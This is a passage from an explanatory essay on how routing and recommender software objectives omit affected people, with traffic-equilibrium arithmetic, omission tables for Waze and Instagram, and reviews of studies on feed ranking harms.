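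Even a correctly entered cost can misrepresent the business. Google describes the $30 as the daily payment on the van's loan, but the service adds it only on days when the van goes out. If the spaniel is the only dog booked and the trip takes the same time and distance, the calculated cost of the trip is $50.21. That is more than the $40 penalty for skipping it, so the plan leaves the van parked. The owner owes the bank $30 either way, so she has given a $40 discount to avoid spending $20.21.

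The ratio of the hourly cost to the cost per kilometre also affects which roads the van takes. In the daycare example, a minute of driving costs as much as the petrol for six kilometres, so the software would add up to six kilometres to save one minute. Google's *Example*, a sample request, sets the costs at $40 an hour and $10 a kilometre, so the software would add up to fifteen minutes to save one kilometre. The first van would probably take the ring road, and the second would probably drive straight through town.

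According to Google, an operator can set a hard delivery window, say between two and four in the afternoon, outside which the van may not arrive. Or she can set a preferred latest time and a cost for each hour after it. At $12 an hour, arriving twenty minutes late adds $4 to the cost of the plan, and the software will schedule the delay whenever avoiding it would add more than $4 elsewhere. She can also set a penalty for dropping an order. If she leaves the penalty blank, the order is compulsory, but if she enters zero, the software always drops the order unless another rule requires it.

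In another Google sample, the plan serves every order except the one with the lowest penalty, $5. If a company sets penalties by how much each customer spends, the software will drop its smaller customers' orders first.

Routing software normally treats drivers' breaks as constraints. For example, an operator can require an hour's break in any twelve-hour period, and the plan has to comply. But the hourly cost runs during breaks too, so any rest beyond the required minimum makes a plan more expensive. PTV Logistics' *Overtime cost calculation* describes another way to handle long days, which is to give overtime a price so that the software avoids it where other plans are cheaper. The price reflects what the company pays, so it is the same for a driver who is glad of the extra money and one who has to collect a child at six.

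Many operators probably never think about the costs their routing software uses. Onfleet's *Route Optimization Cost Parameters* explains that the company's delivery software uses a preset objective unless the operator sends its own costs. Yandex, the Russian technology company, sets the costs at 3,000 per vehicle, 100 per hour and 8 per kilometre if the operator leaves the fields blank. It advises customers never to set the hourly or per-kilometre cost to zero, because a route then costs the same whatever its length and the results are chaotic.

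Yandex's advice applies more widely, because software that minimises a total will use any amount of something that isn't counted if that saves a little of something that is. The main costs in Google's list all concern the vehicle, the driver's pay or the customer's order, so idling outside a bedroom window at six in the morning adds nothing to the total.

### Choosing the next courier

Dispatch systems for meals and parcels solve much the same problem repeatedly as orders arrive. Google's service, for instance, lets an operator freeze the parts of a plan already under way and recalculate the rest. It can also limit the time between collection and delivery, which is useful for hot food.

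Suppose a new order comes in at a noodle shop. Ana is already there collecting another meal and could take both, but the new customer would get his noodles twelve minutes late. Ben could deliver them on time, but he would have to ride ten extra minutes to reach the shop. If the company prices lateness at $12 an hour and pays couriers $18 an hour, the late delivery costs $2.40 and Ben's extra ride costs $3.00, so the software assigns the order to Ana.

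If the company pays couriers by the delivery, it pays nothing extra for Ben's ten minutes. An operator who counts only the company's own expenses would enter zero for his time, and the software would send him. Only the pay arrangement differs between the two cases, but because of it Ben loses ten unpaid minutes instead of the customer getting a late delivery.

### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

All the examples so far add up costs for one driver or one company. A navigation app gives each driver the best route for that driver, but because each car slows down the others, these routes are not necessarily the best arrangement for drivers as a group.

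The British economist Arthur Pigou illustrated this in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) with two roads between the same two places, one of which is quicker until it fills up. In 1952 the traffic researcher John Wardrop described two possible traffic patterns. In a *user equilibrium*, no driver can save time by changing route alone. In a *system optimum*, the total burden on everyone counted is as low as possible.

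In a simple example, 1,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town each morning. The main road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. A side street takes 10 minutes when empty, and each car adds a fiftieth of a minute for everyone on it, so with *x* cars it takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes.

If drivers choose for themselves, they will keep moving to the side street as long as it is quicker. It stops being quicker when 10 + *x*/50 = 20, which happens at 500 cars. Everyone then takes 20 minutes, for a total of 20,000 driver-minutes. This is the user equilibrium. Every driver would still take 20 minutes if the town closed the side street, so the residents put up with 500 cars a morning that save nobody any time.

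When one more car joins *x* cars on the side street, its driver saves 10 − *x*/50 minutes compared with the main road. But the car delays each of the *x* others by a fiftieth of a minute, or *x*/50 minutes in all. The best number for drivers as a group is 250 cars, where the saving equals the delay (10 − *x*/50 = *x*/50). The side street then takes 15 minutes, and the total is 250 × 15 + 750 × 20 = 18,750 driver-minutes.

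This total still leaves out the people who live on the side street. Suppose each passing car delays them by a total of 5 minutes, for example if a hundred households each lose three seconds getting out of their driveways. One more car is now worthwhile only if its driver saves at least as much time as the other drivers and the residents lose. The balance becomes 10 − *x*/50 = *x*/50 + 5, and the best number falls to 125. If each car delays the residents by a total of 10 minutes, the best number is zero, because even the first driver saves only 10 minutes by taking the shortcut.

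| Cars on side street | Minutes on side street | Drivers' total | Total with 5 minutes per car for residents | Total with 10 minutes per car for residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no traffic | 20,000 | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| 125 | 12.5 | 19,062.5 | **19,687.5** | 20,312.5 |
| 250 | 15 | **18,750** | 20,000 | 21,250 |
| 500 | 20 | 20,000 | 22,500 | 25,000 |

At 5 minutes per car, the drivers' own optimum of 250 cars is no better overall than closing the street. Cutting traffic from 500 cars to 250 would still improve matters considerably, but the best number is 125. "System optimum" therefore means little until someone specifies who is included in the system.

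Pigou's general remedy was to charge people for the full harm they impose on others. In the case with 125 cars, the charge per car would be the money value of 7.5 minutes, with 2.5 for delaying other drivers and 5 for the harm to residents. Driving time plus the charge on the side street would then equal 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 minutes, the same as the main road, so nobody would have a reason to switch.

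Smaller adjustments can achieve much of the gain for drivers. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González tested a central routing scheme with different weights on the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant collective travel time. Likewise, if each driver on the two roads took account of only half the delay they cause to others, about 333 would use the side street and the total would be about 18,889 driver-minutes, which achieves almost nine tenths of the possible saving.

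Unlike in the example, real main roads slow down as they fill, so each car that leaves one helps the drivers who stay. Accounting for this would raise the best number of cars to send down the side street. The figure of 5 minutes per car is also invented. A resident's loss is difficult to measure, and some losses, such as a child no longer being able to cycle to a friend's house, don't convert neatly into minutes.

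Real apps may also do worse than the equilibrium. If an app sent all 1,000 drivers to the side street before its forecast reflected the added traffic, driving down it would take 30 minutes. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018) hypothesised that Google Maps chose routes reactively, although Google does not publish its method. Google's later description emphasises predicting traffic, so the problem may have become smaller.

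### Why an app would still offer the shortcut

Even an operator that knew all this would have good commercial reasons to give each driver the quickest route. Arora and Kreidieh wrote in *The power of collaboration* (July 2026), an account of their research at Google, that all the top navigation products routed each vehicle individually as standard and that none yet optimised traffic across the whole system.

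Users can easily compare arrival times. Suppose one app served all 1,000 drivers and held the side street at 250 cars. The other 750 drivers would still take 20 minutes, but they would know the side street takes 15. A rival app could win any of them by sending them that way. The first driver to switch would save almost 5 minutes, while the 250 already on the side street would lose a combined total of about 5 minutes. More drivers would switch until the side street had 500 cars again, and the rival's customers would no longer save any time.

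Drivers can also reject a route without switching to a rival app. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who refuse a recommendation and go back to a familiar or direct route. If a driver has always taken the side street to work, telling them to stay on the main road may only get them into the habit of ignoring the app.

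The measures that companies use also discourage them from slowing one driver to benefit others. If an app sends a driver the longer way round, that driver arrives later, while everyone on the road benefits, including customers of other apps. If the driver ignores the advice, a company that judges routes as Amap does would rate the recommendation as worse. Fuel-saving routes avoid some of this difficulty because the driver who gives up a few minutes also saves money.

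Competition doesn't excuse every choice, because an app with most of the drivers in a town could give up a few seconds per trip without many people noticing. A law that bound all apps equally would also remove the fear of losing customers to a rival. But a smaller company acting alone may achieve very little. In the two-road example, an app with 40% of the drivers could keep all of them off the side street, and 500 of the other 600 would still fill it. Only an app with at least 75% of the drivers could hold the street at 250 cars. Real drivers adjust less completely than those in the example, and Google's trial in ten cities found some benefit from rerouting a small share of trips, but the example shows why a company might see no point in going first.

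## Finding what the objective leaves out

In the two-road example, adding the residents' lost minutes cut the best number of cars on the side street from 250 to 125. The calculation was easy once the table had a column for the residents. Real software doesn't come with a list of everyone it affects, so someone first has to work out whom to count.

### Listing people and effects

Finding what an objective leaves out starts with listing the people the system affects. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) names users, content producers, platforms and non-users as the parties a recommender has to serve. Non-users are the easiest to forget because they have no account. One way to find them is to take a single output and list everyone it affects. A recommended video affects the viewer, but also the brother trying to sleep in the same room, the stranger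 in the background of the shot, and the other video makers who lost the slot. A shortcut affects the driver sent down it, the drivers already on it and the people who live along it. It also helps people on the main road, which carries one car fewer. People who benefit belong on the list too, because a list of harms alone would make every system look bad.

The next step is to list the effects on each person over a day, a year and longer. Stray and colleagues observe that entertaining material may satisfy people immediately while informative material may benefit them later, and that benefits to society often take longer to appear than benefits to one person. A team that considers only same-day effects will miss most of these later benefits.

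Then give each effect one of four marks:

- *Counted*: a change in the effect changes the score in the right direction.
- *Poor proxy*: the objective contains a proxy for the effect, but the proxy can improve while the effect gets worse.
- *Constrained*: the effect has a limit, and the software ignores anything short of it.
- *Absent*: the effect could double tomorrow without changing the score.

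The table below applies the marks to Instagram's feed and to Waze in a town like Leonia. The Instagram marks rest on Meta's description of the feed, *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. Meta lists ten predictions there without their weights and describes them as only some of the significant ones, so its engineers might correct a mark or two. The Waze marks assume, as Kulynych and colleagues do, that the app looks for the fastest route, adjusted for the preferences it now learns from each driver. An entry means the effect could happen, not that anyone has shown it to be large.

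| Who | Over a day | Over a year | Over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: viewer | Enjoyment: poor proxy. Sleep: absent | Contact with friends: poor proxy. Schoolwork: absent | Health: absent |
| Instagram: people who post | Reaching followers: poor proxy | Income from an audience: absent | Pressure to change what they make: absent |
| Instagram: people whom posts attack | Abuse: constrained | Reputation: absent | Willingness to speak in public: absent |
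| Instagram: viewer's household | Disturbed nights: absent | Time together: absent | Family relations: absent |
| Waze: driver | Travel time: counted | Dislike of certain roads: poor proxy | Knowing the way unaided: absent |
| Waze: other drivers | Delay from one more car: absent | Less predictable journeys: absent | Fewer quiet alternatives: absent |
| Waze: residents | Getting out of the driveway: absent. Legal street closures: constrained | Noise and broken sleep: absent | Children cycling to friends' houses: absent |
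| Waze: the town | Traffic policing: absent | Road repairs: absent | Where families choose to live: absent |

Nothing in the Instagram rows is marked "counted". All ten predictions depend on what the viewer does inside the app, such as turning on the sound or swiping through a set of pictures. Even the prediction of whether somebody will enjoy a post relies on time spent and on "positive" actions, which for Meta include commenting, even when the comment is angry. Waze does count the time a driver wants to save, but nothing else in its four rows is marked "counted".

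### Why effects go missing

Objectives leave out many effects because nobody records them. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, point out that data often represents whatever is easy to capture. Drivers' phones report their speed throughout a trip, but no device reports how long a woman waits in her driveway. Gaps in the data can be hard to correct even when a company tries. Pokémon Go placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in the data behind its maps, and its maker had difficulty fixing this.

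A company may leave other effects out of the objective because they emerge too slowly, even if it cares about them a great deal. A subscription service, for example, depends on customers who stay for years, yet Stray and colleagues report that current recommenders have difficulty with long-term outcomes.

Rare but severe harms barely change an average, so tests can miss them. Suppose a new feed seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. A two-week test with 50,000 people on the new version would then contain a quarter of a case on average. Most such tests would find no cases, and a company that did find one could not tell whether the feed had caused it. If the company launched the feed to 500 million people, the feed would seriously harm 5,000 of them a month.

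Harm to non-users is even harder to find. Overdorf and colleagues note that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people who are affected by its routes but don't use it. A driver who dislikes a route can at least leave it, and the app will register that.

The most awkward cases are harms that the software records as success. One of Meta's ten predictions is how likely the first post is to keep a person in the feed during that session, and one input to that prediction is how long the rest of the session lasted. A teenager's hour in the app after midnight therefore counts in favour of whatever post came first. The objective leaves out sleep, and losing sleep tends to raise the score.

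*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) sorts omissions by the mistake that caused them, using categories that go back to the sociologist Robert Merton. The mistakes are ignorance, error (a false assumption) and what Merton called immediacy of interests, which is a focus on short-term results. The paper illustrates ignorance with an office that gives each employee a time slot at the water cooler to shorten queues. The queues shrink, but colleagues also have fewer of the chats in which they trade ideas. Although the employees work for the company, the paper classes them as external stakeholders because nobody included their goals in the objective.

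The proposed remedy is to add a term to the objective for the value of each pair of colleagues' chat. Suppose Ada and Ben would queue for a total of six minutes if they shared a slot, and not at all otherwise. The original objective separates them, but the revised one puts them together if their chat is worth ten minutes of work. The full procedure has six steps: write down the original objective, find everyone affected, identify the mistake, choose a way to measure the effect, look for knock-on effects and feedback, and decide where in the organisation to deal with the problem, such as in daily operations, rules, monitoring or long-term strategy.

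Considering feedback is a useful addition to the omission table. If tired employees make customers angry, and angry customers make employees more tired, a one-off estimate of the harm will be too low. Nokhiz and colleagues offer three illustrative cases but no trial, so nobody knows whether teams that follow the six steps find more omissions than teams that don't. They also acknowledge that people may classify the same mistake differently and that the method can't settle conflicts of value, such as whether to displace a household to save an hour of roadworks.

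Overdorf and colleagues would add deliberate omission as a cause. A company may know what its objective leaves out and keep it that way because the omission is profitable. A table of effects won't fix that, although it does make it harder for the company to claim ignorance.

### What optimisation does to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of what happens to the things an objective omits. In the model, a person cares about several things and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the things draw on a shared, limited resource, so once it is fully used, more of one means less of another. The objective never changes, and the machine raises it as far as possible.

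Under these assumptions, if the machine reaches a final result, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the objective counts viewing but not sleep, and sleep is still above its lowest possible level. The machine can still raise the objective by converting a little sleep into more viewing, so it hasn't reached a final result.

The damage may come late. Suppose a person splits four free hours between *e* hours on a feed and *s* hours of extra sleep. The true value of the evening is √*e* + √*s*, so the first hour of either is worth more than the fourth. The person starts with one hour on the feed, and the software then maximises *e* alone.

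| Hours on feed (*e*) | Hours of sleep (*s*) | True value (√*e* + √*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 2 | **2.83** |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.73 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 |

The company's first test raises viewing from one hour to an hour and a half, and its second raises it to two hours. Both make the person better off. An accurate survey of users would confirm this, giving the company good evidence that more viewing makes people happier. The next half-hour lowers the person's well-being by only 0.02, which a survey would hardly pick up. The last half-hour lowers it by 0.58, which cancels the remaining gain. At three hours, the person is only as well off as at the start, although viewing has tripled.

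Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed where four things matter: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. They tried every pair as the objective, and each time the total eventually fell below its starting point.

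A further theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough. The second condition fails for the evening above, because nobody can sleep less than zero hours, so the loss stops at 2.00. It might hold for a shop whose software maximises purchases, since a customer can keep going further into debt.

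Real systems often break the assumptions. The most important is probably that the objective and what it leaves out compete for a shared resource. If a feed replaces dull posts with funny ones and people still put the phone down after an hour, they don't lose any sleep. Google's fuel-saving routes even reduce emissions, an omitted harm. Optimisation may also stop early because people get bored or a rival app is better.

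The objective can also change over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps can keep improving matters if the person regularly resets the objective to whatever matters most at that point, and if the machine sacrifices omitted things only when it gains something by doing so. After one hour on the feed, another minute of viewing is worth about 1.7 times as much as a minute of sleep, so the objective can count only viewing for now. After two hours, the minutes are worth the same, and it is time to stop. They also show that the loss disappears if the machine holds everything omitted constant, though that is hard to do for things nobody has listed.

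However, the model has only one person, who both suffers from a bad objective and can change it. In Leonia, the woman who has trouble getting out of her driveway can't change Waze's objective, and the people who can change it don't have that problem, so regular revision protects her only if somebody asks her about the harm.

### Treating every user equally

Computer scientists often respond to harmful software with fairness tests, which typically compare how the software treats different groups. Suppose such a test found that Waze saves rich and poor drivers six minutes each. Waze would pass even though it still sent cars through Leonia, because the test compares only drivers and leaves out the town's residents.

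Kulynych, Overdorf and their colleagues object mainly that fairness tests examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs, while many harms happen afterwards in the street. They also object that the tests measure how an outcome is shared, not whether it is good. Overdorf and colleagues use the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, where a fair system could give drivers of every background the same chance of finding passengers and still leave them all with low wages.

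Fairness fixes also depend on the company. Kulynych and colleagues imagine an ideal company that wants to maximise social benefit along with its own. It can only maximise the benefit as it understands it, so if it knows its users' needs but nobody else's, it will achieve less than it could have with full knowledge. The paper defines the externality as that shortfall. A real company may also lack the money or the desire to account for every street.

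Fairness tests could also cover people who don't use the software. A test could compare through traffic on rich and poor streets, which would be a real improvement. But somebody would have to collect the data, and even if every street had an equal share of cars, each could still have too many. The objection that fairness tests leave out non-users is strongest against the tests a company can run on its own records.

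### Acting from outside

If the company can't or won't include the people it affects, Kulynych and colleagues propose that those people change the software's inputs, using tools they call protective optimisation technologies. People were already improvising such tools. Residents bothered by Waze traffic reported road closures and jams on their own streets. Uber drivers agreed to switch off their apps together so that drivers looked scarce and fares rose, then switched them back on. One academic technique fills a street with simulated phones so that Waze registers a traffic jam.

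Kulynych and colleagues asked which streets Leonia should slow down, with speed bumps or stop signs for example, so that crossing the town always takes at least as long as staying on the highway. Their program picks the solution that alters the smallest total length of road. If the town can make any chosen street 25% slower, Waze starts diverting cars only when highway traffic drops below 26 miles an hour, instead of 31. If it can make them 75% slower, the threshold drops to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, slowing the chosen streets by 75% lowers the threshold from 16 miles an hour to below 10.

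The speed bumps slow residents too, and the people of Lieusaint would lose more time than those of Leonia. If traffic on the highway stops, the town becomes the quicker route whatever it does to its streets. The cars may also go through the next town instead. That town could install its own speed bumps, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that in such an arms race the side with the most knowledge and money is likely to win.

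An app that receives speeds from phones on a street can also detect a false closure report fairly easily, and such reports mislead the residents' own visitors. These tools are better seen as a last resort, and perhaps as a way to make a company notice people it has left out, than as a substitute for including those people in the objective.

### When an omission matters

Every objective omits something, so one could object that an omission table will always be full of entries marked "absent" and proves nothing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that objectives are incomplete, arguing that human preferences are too complex to write down. But they note that most known cases of software exploiting a faulty objective have been benign and that people can typically fix them.

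The paper's own theorems concern machines far more capable than a feed or a route planner. If such a machine pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, it tends towards catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information. But limited optimisation can leave people better off than no optimisation, even with very little information about what they want. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The evening with the feed follows the same pattern, with the best result at two hours.

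Small omissions may do little harm. For one class of smooth functions, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the harm grows roughly with the square of the company's error about social benefit, so halving a small error would remove about three quarters of the harm.

The kind of error in a score matters as well as its size. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It treats a score as true value plus an error, and examines what happens to the value as one selects for higher scores. If value and error are unrelated, both follow bell curves, and value has three times the variance of error, then each extra point of score still comes with about three quarters of a point of value, so the score exaggerates the gain but remains worth pursuing.

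Optimising a score can do harm when a few items get enormous scores for bad reasons. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme value. In one example, which Majka and El-Mhamdi built so that large errors go with low value, the value of the top-scoring items falls towards its minimum. Posts that provoke hundreds of angry replies could get high scores for bad reasons in this way. A feed's operator can check whether they do by asking people about the highest-scoring posts separately from the rest.

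An entry marked "absent" therefore deserves attention when the software optimises hard, its gains use up something that the omitted effect also needs, and the people affected cannot push back. Waze's objective leaves out the quality of the coffee along the route, but a fast trip doesn't use up anything that good coffee depends on, and a driver who wants a better cup can stop elsewhere. All three conditions hold for the residents of a side street. Waze looks for the quickest route on every trip, the cars it sends take up road that residents need to get in and out of their driveways, and residents who aren't travelling have no way to object through the app.

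People who post on Instagram are a less clear case. They compete for limited attention, and the software ranks them many times a day. But Meta needs their posts, so being able to complain, post elsewhere or stop posting gives them some protection, though much more to a singer with ten million followers than to one with two hundred.

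## Measuring who is harmed by recommenders

The omission table shows only that a feed could keep a teenager from sleeping or damage a stranger's reputation. To learn how often that happens, and to whom, researchers have to compare people who get the feed with people who don't, and then choose which numbers to report, usually an average.

### How an average hides the worst cases

Suppose a video app tests a new feed, and researchers measure users' well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. The feed pleases people who watch for ten minutes and badly hurts a few who can't stop watching.

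| Group | People | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 9,000 | +0.4 | +3,600 |
| Frequent users | 900 | −1 | −900 |
| Heaviest users | 100 | −27 | −2,700 |
| **All users** | **10,000** | **0** | **0** |
| Non-users who live with them | 2,000 | −1 | −2,000 |

One user in a hundred has lost 27 points, but the average user is as well off as before, so a company that looked only at the average would see no reason to hold back the launch. The company's test would not include the housemates in the last row.

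Researchers can expose the problem by reporting the result for each group separately. They should group people by how much they used the app before the test, because the new feed may turn moderate users into heavy ones. They should also choose the groups in advance, because someone who searches through twenty groups afterwards will typically find one with a "significant" effect by chance.

Measuring harm to a small group also requires a large test. With 10,000 people on each version of the feed, each side includes 100 of the heaviest users. If scores typically differ by 20 points from person to person, the estimate for that group will be off by about 3 points, and a loss of 27 is unmistakable. With 400 people on each side, each includes only four of the heaviest users, the typical error is 14 points, and the same loss could be chance. A study of that size can correctly report no average effect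 but provide almost no information about the people most at risk, unless the researchers deliberately recruit extra heavy users.

Another useful figure is the share of people who get much worse. Some people will have a bad month whatever feed they see, so this share also needs a comparison. If 5% of people on the new feed drop by 20 points or more, compared with 4% on the old one, the new feed has added about one bad outcome per hundred users.

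### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed of tweets from the accounts each user followed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown them. Each user then rated all of these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order.

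The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents both rose by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of that size takes a tweet from the middle of the chronological feed's ratings to above 59% of them. Anger expressed in the tweets rose by 0.47, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12), and they thought worse of their political opponents after reading (0.17).

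People preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones by only 0.06 when asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like them. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a team that judged the feed by time spent would have called it a clear success.

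Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's feed, but nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking users what they want evidently helps them avoid being insulted, but it does much less for their opponents, because each feed reflects only its own reader's preferences.

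Because each person rated both sets of tweets in the same sitting, the comparison is good evidence about what the ranking selected and how people immediately reacted. But the participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and a single sitting can't show whether the anger lasts even a few hours. The ranking's true effect could be larger than the measured one, because the ranking also influenced the chronological feed. People had found some of the accounts they followed through the ranked feed, and tweet authors may have learned to write for it.

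### Turning a feed off, and turning it on

Lasting effects have been harder to find. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), those users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Related studies of like-minded posts and political news on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

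People who expected larger effects raised several objections. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment, like a short A/B test, couldn't capture how ranking changes what people write. Gauthier and colleagues add that a company can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, and that studies run in partnership with a platform raise other concerns. The experiments might have missed an effect for these reasons, but the objections aren't evidence that there was one.

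Some evidence comes from an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

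| | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement (standard deviations) | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and news (standard deviations) | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4%, not significant |
| Polarisation and party loyalty | no significant change | no significant change |

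The effect on views of the Trump investigations was only 0.08, smaller than the effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Even so, about one in eighteen people who switched to the algorithm took a view of the investigations that they would not otherwise have held.

The difference between the two columns probably comes from whom people follow. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps following the accounts it led them to, so the 2020 experiments could have found no effect even if ranking had changed people's views years earlier. The difference could also come from the kind of people who had chosen the chronological feed, who were older, better educated and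 keener on news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

A single average would have concealed the shift in this experiment. If turning the algorithm off really has no effect, pooling all participants would have shrunk the shift from 0.12 to about 0.03, probably too small to detect with 5,000 people. Splitting the sample by party suggests that Republicans and independents account for the shift while Democrats barely moved, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test this reliably.

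X's formula didn't account for these changes in political opinion, and X's users didn't ask for them. Such a change isn't a harm in itself, and some of these readers may have met arguments they found convincing. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. The polarisation result for X's users matched the one for Facebook's users three years earlier, so that part of the 2020 findings has held up better than the part about political views.

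The experiment also recorded who gained and lost space in the feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27% and entertainers' from 42% to 52%. The typical post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic one. Part of that gap exists because chronological posts are newer and have had less time to collect likes, but small accounts probably do lose exposure. These figures don't show how much the creators who lost space earn or how many stop posting. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise creators instead of viewers, and even then one creator's extra views would partly be taken from other creators.

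### What people would pay for everyone to leave

Most experiments on social media leave out non-users because they have no account to change. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, included them by asking about money. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and ran a similar survey about Instagram with 235 users and 25 non-users.

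The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they let each student choose between keeping things as they were and switching off every participant's account, including their own, and asked how much the student would pay, or want to be paid, to have the accounts switched off. Non-users answered only this last question, about other people's accounts.

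To encourage honest answers, the researchers had a computer draw the payment. A student who asked for less than the drawn amount could be chosen to quit and would receive that amount. Asking for more could therefore lose her the deal but could never raise the payment.

| Average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| User leaves after other participants have been asked to | wants $39 | wants $37 |
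| All participants leave: users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants leave: non-users | would pay $65 | would pay $39 |

The first row uses economists' usual measure of what a product is worth to people, and by that measure TikTok looks valuable. The third row shows that the same people would, on average, be happier if nobody at their university had it. Both can be true because someone who quits by themselves misses what everyone else is talking about. For the average TikTok user, being the only one without the app is $79 worse than nobody having it ($55 plus $24). Non-users put their loss at $65. The two figures come from different people answering different questions, so their closeness makes the result easier to believe.

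The averages here also hide differences between users. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have the platform switched off for everyone, but many others wanted to keep it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on a platform among users who would prefer it not to exist. As a check, the researchers ran the experiment with map apps. People wanted to keep those even if everyone else would lose them too, so the students' answers about social media didn't just reflect a dislike of phones.

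According to the 2026 summary, TikTok users and non-users would pay an average of $43 for the switch-off. This average depends on the share of non-users, who made up 48% of the final sample but only 34% of the students who started the survey. With a 34% share, the average would be about $38.

A larger worry is that the people who refused to take part were probably fonder of the apps than those who agreed. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed. In the Instagram survey, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. No mass switch-off took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram survey on average put the chance of it happening at 45%. The Instagram figure for non-users is based on 25 people and could easily be far off.

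The students were also pricing the whole platform, including its messages, gossip and influence on campus life. Changing the ranking formula would leave most of that in place, so the $24 and the $65 don't measure the cost of a badly chosen objective.

### Meta's own figures on teenagers

Some of the most detailed evidence about teenagers comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In August 2026, a judge held the company partly responsible for a mental health crisis among the state's young people. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains extracts from Meta's internal research.

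An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app late at night, at times "likely displacing sleep for most people". Among New Mexico teenagers on Facebook, the 1% who used it most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. Another presentation, from June 2023, described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms" and noted that the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

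Companies should report figures like these alongside their averages. A figure for average sleep would largely hide the 7.4% of teenagers who were night-time users, because it would mostly reflect the other 92.6%. Meta had no motive to exaggerate the problem, so its figures are good evidence that the behaviour was common. They are weaker evidence about cause, because some of those teenagers would have been awake at one in the morning anyway, with a television or a book, and because the 18.3% figure depends on what Meta's researchers chose to call problematic.

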